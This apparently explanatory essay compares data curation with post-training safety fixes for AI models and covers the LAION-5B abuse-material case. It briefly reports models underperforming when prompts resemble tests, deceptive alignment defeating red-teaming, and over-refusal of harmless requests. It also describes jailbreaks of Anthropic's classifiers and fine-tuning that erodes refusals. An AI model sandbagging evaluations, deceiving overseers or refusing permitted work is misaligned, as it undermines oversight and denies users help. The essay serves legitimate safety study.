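# Building AI safety into training data: curation, representativeness and data governance compared with fixes applied after training

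## The argument for building safety into training data

Developers train modern AI systems by having software adjust millions or billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the system predicts or classifies its training data well. Nobody programs the resulting skills line by line, so the data strongly affects what the system can do, how it behaves and whom it works for. Data curation means choosing, removing, rewriting, adding and weighting that data, and some researchers and regulators regard it as the main way to make an AI system safe. The alternative is to train on almost everything available and then rely on post-hoc fixes, which are safety measures applied after the first and largest stage of training.

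Developers can build safety into training data and also apply fixes after training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose safety work consisted of filtering the data beforehand and training for safety afterwards. The disagreement is over how much to rely on each approach and whether either can replace the other.

### The stages of training

To build a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, developers first gather text from the web, books and computer code, delete duplicates and throw out pages they do not want. At this point they can still record provenance, which covers where each piece of data came from, who made it, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. They can also apply pretraining data filtering, which removes chosen material before the model has learned anything from it. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety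 Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), developers mostly filter with simple rules that catch only a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, but left filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the data. The software has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely, and repeats this across the whole collection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 500 billion tokens at this stage to train models for studying the filtering of biological knowledge, and those models are small by current standards. Developers can also insert or rewrite text during pretraining, but they then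 have to decide how early to introduce the new material.

Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality data such as mathematics, code and worked instructions. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. O'Brien and colleagues call the same stage annealing and used 50 billion tokens for it, a tenth of what they used for pretraining. Filtering at this stage involves far less text, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

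Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that human or automated judges prefer. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning, which alters the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some material, usually happens at this stage too. Both methods also require someone to choose data, so the dispute is about whether to address safety before or after pretraining ends.

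The last stage is deployment, when a company puts the model into a product, adds filters that check requests and answers, and watches for misuse. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

Systems that score or sort things go through fewer steps. For example, a model that detects eye disease learns from labelled photographs and produces a score, and a clinic acts when the score passes some threshold. The data work is deciding whose eyes to photograph, which cameras to use, and who labels the photographs. A fix after training may be as simple as moving the threshold.

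### Open weights

All the safeguards a developer adds at deployment depend on the developer running the model. When a company serves a model from its own computers, users send requests and get answers without access to the parameters. The company can block a request, close an account, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model.

Developers lose all of that control on the day they release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The new holder can leave out the input and output filters, which are separate software, and can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. No one can recall the copies. The only safeguards built into every copy are those in the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues describe downstream users' freedom to modify those weights arbitrarily as the defining challenge for open-weight safety. The key property is therefore tamper resistance, meaning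 how much data, computing and skill someone needs to undo a safeguard by altering the model.

The problem is pressing because the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A safeguard that works only on a company's servers therefore helps only until a comparable model is available without it. The distinction between open and closed models is not absolute, since some companies let customers fine-tune models they cannot download, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open one.

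### How the argument developed

Two papers from 2021 did much to shape the case for data work, and neither had weapons in mind.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) in response to a race to train language models on more text. Google's BERT had used 16 gigabytes of text in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 used 570 a year later. They argued that collecting more of the web does not represent humanity more fairly, because young people and people in rich countries write more of it than others do. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. They also warned of "documentation debt", which developers incur when their datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting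 only as much data as that budget could cover.

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to think about "what to put in", and criticised scraping everything and then trying to remove the bad parts. By that standard, much of what is now called data curation, including removing dangerous biology from scraped web text, is a more careful version of the practice they objected to.

The other paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), came from Google and drew on interviews with 53 people who were building AI for health, farming, road safety, conservation and similar fields in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. It gave the name "data cascades" to chains of events in which a data problem causes compounding harm later. One team trained an eye disease model on clean images, and it failed in use when images had small specks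 of dust on them. A system for detecting traffic violations stopped working after wind and rain slightly shifted its roadside cameras. In India, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers discovered that most past attacks were missing from their data.

Of those interviewed, 92% reported at least one cascade. Some cascades took two or three years to surface, almost always after deployment, and Sambasivan and colleagues judged that earlier care would often have prevented them. The 92% is not a failure rate for AI projects in general, because practitioners were reporting on their own projects and the researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts. Training data was also not at fault in every case. When a camera moves after installation, the fault is in the live data. Curation before training cannot prevent this, though more varied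 training images might reduce the effect.

In the following years "data-centric AI" became a recognised field. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, describe a shift from designing better models for fixed datasets to improving the datasets, and mention a competition in which entrants could change only the data. Most of this work aimed to improve accuracy and reliability. The security argument became stronger as models improved. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Most of those safeguards would be unavailable for an open-weight model with the same abilities, so keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start began to look attractive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus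 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists work on pretraining data among the powerful ways to control what models can do and what they tend to do.

### The argument in four premises

Its advocates rarely set the argument out in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A model gets its knowledge and its tendencies from its training data.
2. Later training suppresses unwanted knowledge and tendencies without removing them.
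3. What a model never learned is hard for anyone to restore.
4. Developers can separate harmful data from useful data at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, a developer who leaves safety until after pretraining is covering up a problem that it could have avoided.

Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, bases the case for curation on the fact that models represent the data they learned from, so someone has to make sure they learn the right things from it. But models also generalise. A model may infer a fact that no document states, or combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful, and then deleting the obvious documents will not be enough.

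The case against post-hoc fixes rests mainly on the claim that they suppress abilities without removing them. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. If a model appears to have lost a skill, but a little further training restores it with far fewer examples than learning it from nothing would take, the skill was probably there all along. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, says that unlearning may suppress a behaviour and leave the knowledge in place. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) says that safety training confined to the end may stay "shallow and fragile". The claim about suppression is a generalisation about current methods, and a better unlearning method could make it false.

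The third premise, which O'Brien and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that an attacker will find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that could not learn the relevant material during pretraining. The attacker would have to find the missing material, prepare it, and pay for enough training to teach it to the model. Restoring the knowledge could still be possible. The hypothesis also covers only knowledge stored in the model's weights, so it leaves open what happens when a user gives the model the relevant document.

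Whether the separation is practical depends first on the filter's accuracy, and then on how much computing it requires. Precision is the share of removed items that deserved removal, and recall is the share of items deserving removal that the filter caught. A stricter filter usually raises recall and lowers precision. Since pretraining collections run to hundreds of millions of documents or more, even a low error rate means many documents wrongly removed or wrongly kept. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, an online essay that argues for "prevention over mitigation", estimates that having a language model assess a whole pretraining collection would add about 4.3% to the cost of training a model like GPT-3. The essay is a proposal, and its author had trained no models to test it.

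Curation is worth doing if models learn from data and filtering is affordable. Showing that it does something post-hoc fixes cannot also requires the claims about suppression and restoration, which matter most when an adversary can alter the weights. If a model never leaves a company's servers, suppressing the knowledge and putting the model behind a good filter may be safe enough.

### The case against

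Critics of the data-first approach can accept that models learn from data and still think safety work should focus elsewhere. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) want regulators to pay more attention to data, but they hold that "models alone are not harmful". They argue that risk arises when someone combines a model with particular data for a particular purpose. The same virology helps a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. Filtering training data cannot distinguish between them because it happens before either makes a request, whereas a safeguard at deployment can take account of the request and sometimes of the person making it. Gupta and colleagues also point out that models now take in new information during use, through prompts and document search, so controlling training data only partly controls the information available to a model.

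Filters can also remove useful knowledge, because much of what they target is dual-use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding ability, which is very valuable commercially but also useful for cyberattacks. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* concedes that a model that had never read deceptive text might be worse at detecting deception. Rogers reports a proposal by Goldberg and Buckman to keep the bad material so that the model can learn what hate speech looks like and use that knowledge to block it in its output. Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful, and communities differ on this.

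Speed is probably the strongest practical consideration. A developer can close a gap in an output filter within days, but has to train a new model to fix a gap in a pretraining filter. Bender and colleagues themselves doubted that even large corporations could fully retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in social language. The *Singapore Consensus* calls experiments on pretraining data expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, so developers also learn more slowly from their mistakes.

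Rogers argues that whether data work or an algorithmic fix works better for a given problem is an empirical question, and that the two can be combined. An algorithmic fix still requires data work, since testing a hate-speech filter means defining hate speech, collecting examples and checking that they do not overlap with the training data. Rogers adds that developers cannot avoid curating, because taking whatever text is easiest to scrape is also a choice about what the model will learn. This is a good reply to the view that uncurated data is neutral, but it does not help a developer who must quickly fix a fault in a model already in use.

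### Three different targets

The term "harmful data" covers at least three different problems, though both sides often treat them as one. The four premises apply better to some of these problems than to others.

The argument best suits dangerous knowledge, meaning facts or methods that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The developer wants the model not to learn this subject, called the forget domain, but to keep everything else it should know, called the retain domain. The practical question is how well a filter can separate the two. Advocates also hope that such specialist knowledge is difficult for a model to reconstruct from general text.

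Harmful conduct concerns what a model tends to do with what it knows, such as whether it insults people, deceives them or goes along with a dangerous request. Removing all examples of such conduct from the training data is a much less natural goal here. Lying and cruelty appear throughout novels, history and ordinary conversation, and a model has to know what manipulation is to recognise it. Bengio and colleagues note emerging evidence that removing data may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Some researchers working on conduct therefore add material instead of removing it. *Beyond Safe Data*, for instance, proposes inserting short reflections on safety into the pretraining text at regular intervals.

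Unequal performance across groups is a different problem, because usually nothing in the data is dangerous. A diagnostic model makes more mistakes on some patients because its training data included too few people like them or labeled them less accurately. The standard here is representativeness, how well a dataset reflects the people or cases on which the system will be used, and the remedy is mostly to collect more and better data. Filtering can make the problem worse if it removes what little data there is on a group. The premise about suppressed knowledge has little relevance here, since there is normally no attacker trying to restore a hidden ability. Correcting the model's threshold can be a good fix if its scores still separate the sick from the healthy in the group concerned. If they do not, because the model never learned what the disease looks like in those patients, moving the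 threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms.

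## What fixes applied after training can and cannot do

Developers have four main ways to fix a language model after pretraining: refusal training, unlearning, circuit breaking, and classifiers that screen requests and answers. The first three change the model's weights. They need far less computing than pretraining, but correcting a mistake means training again and releasing a new version. A company can replace its classifiers without changing the model.

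### Refusals and safe completions

In refusal training, developers train the model to imitate polite refusals to harmful requests. They then use reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This changes how the model responds but is not meant to change what it knows. The main drawback for users is over-refusal, when the model refuses harmless requests such as a student's ordinary question about viruses.

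Another weakness is that the model's decision to answer or refuse depends on how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

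With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to training for safe completions, which means grading the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one automated grader scores how well an answer keeps to the safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Detailed instructions for a weapon get s = 0 and therefore no reward, however useful they are. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward too. The model gets the most reward by giving as much help as the policy allows, which for a dual-use question often means a general answer without operational details.

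To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one by each method, and graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful on both. The gains were larger when they compared GPT-5 with o3. On biology prompts, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. In the matched pair, safe completions made the biology answers more helpful but did not increase the share that were safe.

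### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Every copy of an open-weight model starts out with the model's refusal training, but can lose it when someone fine-tunes the copy. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which refusals sometimes collapsed after fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples, none of them harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In 138 runs, they fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data: general instructions, programming tasks, maths problems and medical exam questions. Each run was short, typically using 1,600 examples. In 84 of the runs, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, complied with under 1% of harmful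 requests. After the runs that weakened its refusals, it complied with 34% to 84%.

How much the training weakened refusals depended heavily on the data. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened them in all 21 of the main runs that used it, whereas maths problems and medical questions mostly did not. The exception was the model OLMo 2, which became much more compliant after training on maths problems. Results also varied by chance, and runs that differed only in their random seed could end up as much as 26 points apart. A company that customises a model on harmless data therefore has to retest it every time.

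These figures probably overstate the danger. Cao and colleagues scored whether the opening of an answer complied, not whether the help was any good. The two largest models, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, also complied less than most, with at most 22% of harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that leading companies sell.

Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before fine-tuning, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, with at least 97.7% accuracy. A few tokens later, where the model is about to start its answer, the signal was weaker than before, especially in the models that complied most. Fine-tuning seems to have left the distinction between harmful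 and harmless requests intact while weakening its connection to refusal. A probe can only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it, but the result fits the view that safety training is a thin layer over what a model learned earlier.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that a broken connection of this kind explains why safety training is both fragile and recoverable. Recoverability helps a company that weakens its own model by accident, but it does not protect against deliberate tampering.

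### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. Developers usually fine-tune the model on two sets of text at once. They train it to predict badly or produce scrambled internal activity on text from the domain it should forget, and to behave as before on text from the domain it should retain. The resulting model needs no extra computation to run, and extending unlearning to a new subject takes another short round of training.

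The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, reports that unlearning makes models substantially safer but limits some legitimate uses. It adds that current methods can damage unrelated abilities and do not hold up well against tampering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes the practices of leading AI companies, warns that someone may be able to restore the removed abilities with a small dataset and relatively modest effort. A model may also infer the missing facts from related knowledge it retains. The Forum classes unlearning as exploratory and says that developers rely more on safeguards at deployment.

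This fragility probably arises because the training rewards a model for behaving as if it lacked certain knowledge. Blocking access to that knowledge is enough to earn the reward, and usually changes the weights less than erasing it would.

Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and others introduced in 2024, interferes with a model's internal processing of harmful material. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which can be treated as a direction in space. Developers collect examples of harmful and ordinary text, then retrain the model so that its representations of harmful text point in directions unrelated to the original model's, while its representations of ordinary text stay close to what they were. When the retrained model starts to write dangerous instructions, the changed representations cause it to produce nonsense.

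Circuit breaking can stop attacks that the developers never saw because it acts on the model's internal activity rather than the wording of a request. It doesn't make the model more expensive to run, but it can worsen harmless answers on related subjects. Extending it to new kinds of harm requires collecting new examples and retraining. The protection is included when the weights are released, but someone who has them can fine-tune the model to rebuild the disrupted processing. O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking, among other methods, with data filtering.

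### Screening requests and answers

The strongest evidence for fixes applied after training comes from classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One screens requests, while the other scores each answer as the protected model produces it and can stop it partway. To cover a new threat, the developers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

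Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was more practical. Compared with the model alone, it needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts instead of 14%. However, the blocking rates came from automated tests rather than thousands of hours of attacks by people.

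Anthropic reported that a bug bounty on the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested that generation again and found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of these vulnerabilities got answers to all eight questions in the new test.

Anthropic later replaced the separate classifiers with a system that evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computing, because it reuses activity that the model has already computed, and it sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The system uses 3.5% of the computing that the previous classifiers needed. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests as ones to refuse. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts to break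 it in about 1,700 hours of work, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

There is stronger evidence that cost fell than that security improved. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak during an intermediate version's bug bounty either, but experts working outside the bounty later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort. However, successful attacks often make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks on the first generation cut a Claude model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

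Like other safeguards added at deployment, the classifiers offer no protection once the weights are released. But for a model that stays on a company's servers, the results are strong evidence that data curation is not the only way to deal with dangerous knowledge. An attacker would need many hours of expert work to get degraded answers, and the company can fix the vulnerability afterwards.

### Defence in depth

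In prompt injection, attackers give a model text designed to get round its safeguards. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio et al., 2025) reports that skilled attackers who get ten tries still succeed this way against leading models about half the time.

Developers have responded with defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares these safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together reduce infections a good deal. Some safeguards are outside the model. For example, someone who has obtained instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, whose sale governments can restrict.

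How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, so the second and third add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that, in their own system, the probe's errors overlapped less with an external classifier's errors than two external classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. The probe and one classifier together also beat the two classifiers, which needed more compute.

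Releasing a model's weights removes much of the independence between refusal training and classifiers, because the same person can then defeat both. This is a good argument for adding data filtering as a layer, even if it is imperfect. Filtering also benefits from the other layers, because a classifier on the company's servers may catch a prompt that supplies the filtered-out knowledge.

### What testing before release can show

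Testing can show that a fault exists and whether a fix worked on the cases tested. If a medical model misses more disease in one group of patients, a test with enough of those patients will reveal it, and the developers may then be able to correct the decision threshold.

Faults that come from data are easy to miss, though, because developers often draw their test cases and training data from the same collection. For example, testing on additional clean images would not have exposed the dust problem in the eye disease model that Sambasivan and colleagues described. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that language models' safeguards can fail in languages that are uncommon in the training data, and a test written only in English cannot detect that.

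If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a thousand clean tests, a service that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. Deliberate attackers can cause a higher failure rate because they don't choose their requests at random.

Standard tests can also measure the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models fine-tuned to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, is more flexible because the attackers can adapt to what they find. But the results depend on who the attackers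 are, how long they have and what tools they can use, so the risk is not necessarily low if they find nothing.

For the dispute over data, the most important limit is that evaluators can't tell from a model's behaviour alone what caused it. A model that doesn't answer a question about pathogens may never have learned the material, or may have learned it and then been trained to refuse. It may also be underperforming because something in the prompt resembles a test, a behaviour researchers have observed in experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that red-teaming is not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. Evaluators can learn more by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a little relevant data and seeing how quickly the ability appears.

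When a test exposes a fault, someone still has to find the data that caused it. Outsiders rarely can, because companies disclose little about their training data, and even the developer can do so only with a record of what that data contained.

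## Recording where training data comes from

The best-known format for documenting training data is the datasheet, which Gebru and others proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It is a list of questions for a dataset's creators to answer, covering why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) gives sample questions: who created the dataset and on whose behalf, whether it identifies subpopulations, for example by gender or race, and whether the people in it knew about the data collection.

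Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. They also warn against treating the questions as a checklist.

In practice, people mostly fill in the parts of a dataset's documentation that are easy to write. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public datasets, found that creators described intended uses most fully, followed by their motivation for making the dataset. They said least about collection and processing, and often omitted them entirely, though investigators need those details most. For instance, someone trying to explain why an eye disease model failed on dusty images would want to know how its developers had collected and cleaned the photographs.

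A datasheet also covers only one dataset, but a language model may learn from hundreds. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a machine-readable log for the whole process. For each part of the corpus, the developer records the source, collection method, licence, rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the version used in training. The log also shows who approved the training run and which sources were exempt from the usual rules. A developer who learns that a source was bad could then look up which models were trained on it.

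### Following a dataset through its copies

Datasets rarely stay as their creators released them. Other people combine them into collections and upload these to sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, often without the original source and licence. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has measured how often these details are missing.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. It gathered every licence mentioned on the sharing sites and in the original papers, and kept only those that the creators had attached to the data itself. It recorded whether each licence allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required derived datasets to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, it applied the strictest.

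The sharing sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing reduced that to about 30%. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' labels were too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, but this includes missing labels where the true licence was restrictive. Outright mislabelling was less common. On Hugging Face, 122 datasets, or about 7%, carried a commercial licence although their creators had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Often, someone had mistaken the accompanying code's licence for the data's.

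Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and also checked the terms of the websites and AI models that the content came from. They found that 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours belonged to datasets whose own licence was permissive or missing but which had at least one source that restricted commercial use. Many of the text restrictions come from AI companies that forbid customers to use model output to build competing models. Some of these terms may not be enforceable.

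These audits are mainly about law and consent, and a wrong licence does not make a model dangerous. But a licence is one of the easiest facts to pass on with a dataset, so if it is missing, details of how the data was collected and filtered are probably missing too. The terms for using data also change over time. According to HOLO's *Consent in Crisis* (2024), another of the Initiative's audits covered 14,000 web domains in three common training sets and found that consent to use their data was declining rapidly. A useful record therefore has to include the date of collection.

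### Searching the data and tracing outputs

Anyone who has the corpus can also search it directly. One common method uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

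OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its OLMo language models, uses this kind of index to compare a model's answer with its training data. It finds long passages that appear word for word in both, filters out common phrases, and shows the user the matching documents. This can reveal that a model has copied private text or memorised the answers to a test, but it cannot show that a particular document caused the answer, because the same sentence may appear in thousands of documents and the model may have learned the idea from others that share none of its wording. Testing this directly requires training the model again without the suspect documents, which is rarely affordable.

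Outsiders can usually access a model but not its training data. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) presents a method that lets data owners test whether someone has fine-tuned a model on their data without permission. The paper warns that the same method may expose private information, so better auditing tools can also weaken privacy.

### The LAION-5B case

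LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B as a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers had to download the images from those links. Stability AI and its partners trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with keywords and an automated classifier.

The filters missed some child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as the Stanford researcher David Thiel showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel described the investigation to Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). It began in September 2023 with a tip from outside Stanford. American law did not allow the team to search for such images by looking at them, so they sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image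 and computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image. It then compares the hash with those of known abuse images.

The sample from the tip produced no matches. PhotoDNA also accepted only about five queries a second by default, so checking the whole collection would have taken more than 36 years. The team therefore started with the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. They sent any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material and could confirm them. LAION had also stored a numerical description of each image's content, so the team could search for images similar to the confirmed ones, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, picked out possible abuse images that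 were not yet on any list.

Stanford researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links the researchers checked were already dead, so earlier models may have been trained on abuse images that nobody can now identify.

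LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023. LAION complains in its account of the clean-up, *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), that it heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months.

Cleaning the collection was awkward because a public list of the deleted links would have been a directory of abuse images. In early 2023, LAION had computed exact hashes of its images to guard against people replacing the images behind its links with planted ones. An exact hash changes completely if any part of the file changes. LAION compared its hashes with 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

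Thiel thought that LAION could have filtered out all known abuse images from the start if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. The later results suggest this was too optimistic, at least for exact hashes, because the two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches. The rest matched only Thiel's hashes. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that applies only to material its partners already knew about. Thiel guessed that the true total could be two to five times what his team had found.

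LAION released the cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION also removed about 65 million links that its classifier and keywords had marked as suspicious, or 176 million in a stricter version. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new one and delete the links that were removed. Because the extra removals hide the illegal links among millions of others, the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images.

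None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. Developers have no reliable way to retract data from a trained model, according to *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). Thiel had recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, but in late December 2023 he knew of no platform that had done so. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that the company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face only in August 2024 and described this as a planned retirement.

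By then there were probably thousands of modified versions. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) that November, Thorn reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular tool for producing abuse images in offenders' dark web communities. Other people had also uploaded version 1.5 again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that two of these copies made up about 3.5% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Many of those downloads were no doubt for lawful purposes, but they show that withdrawing the original did little to stop people from getting the model.

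Removing the few thousand illegal links from the dataset might not have prevented the models from producing abuse images either. Thiel said they could do this partly because they had learned from both explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children, and could combine the two. Both kinds of image would have remained in the dataset.

### What developers disclose

Thiel could investigate LAION-5B because LAION had published it. He suspected that other image generators had similar problems to varying degrees, but outsiders could not check. Developers of the leading closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally describe their training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but outsiders can check much less with a summary than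 with a searchable corpus.

Some developers of open-weight models describe their methods in detail without releasing the data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's pretraining data was about 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web text in other languages. Its developers started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents left after deleting exact duplicates. They explain their filters thoroughly, including the formula for measuring a filter's efficiency, but do not name the companies that supplied some of the web pages. Outsiders can therefore criticise the filters' design but cannot check which documents passed them.

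Fully open projects allow that check. Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models and documents how it filtered and mixed the data. For OLMoE, a small model from 2024, it also released the code, training logs and intermediate versions, according to *LAION cleans up its image dataset*, a newsletter article. Researchers can use those versions to study when a skill or fault appeared during training.

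Such openness is becoming less common among the models people download. Longpre and colleagues examined 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models with available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, but only about 39% in 2025. The drop may reflect a change in the kinds of models people download rather than individual developers becoming more secretive. Earlier downloads were mostly of small models for classifying and comparing text, whereas larger generative models are now more popular.

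Developers also have reasons not to disclose their training data. The data is commercially valuable, and publishing it helps copyright holders sue. The LAION case added another reason, because an open project drew public criticism for a problem that its closed competitors may have shared.

### Whether records make models safer

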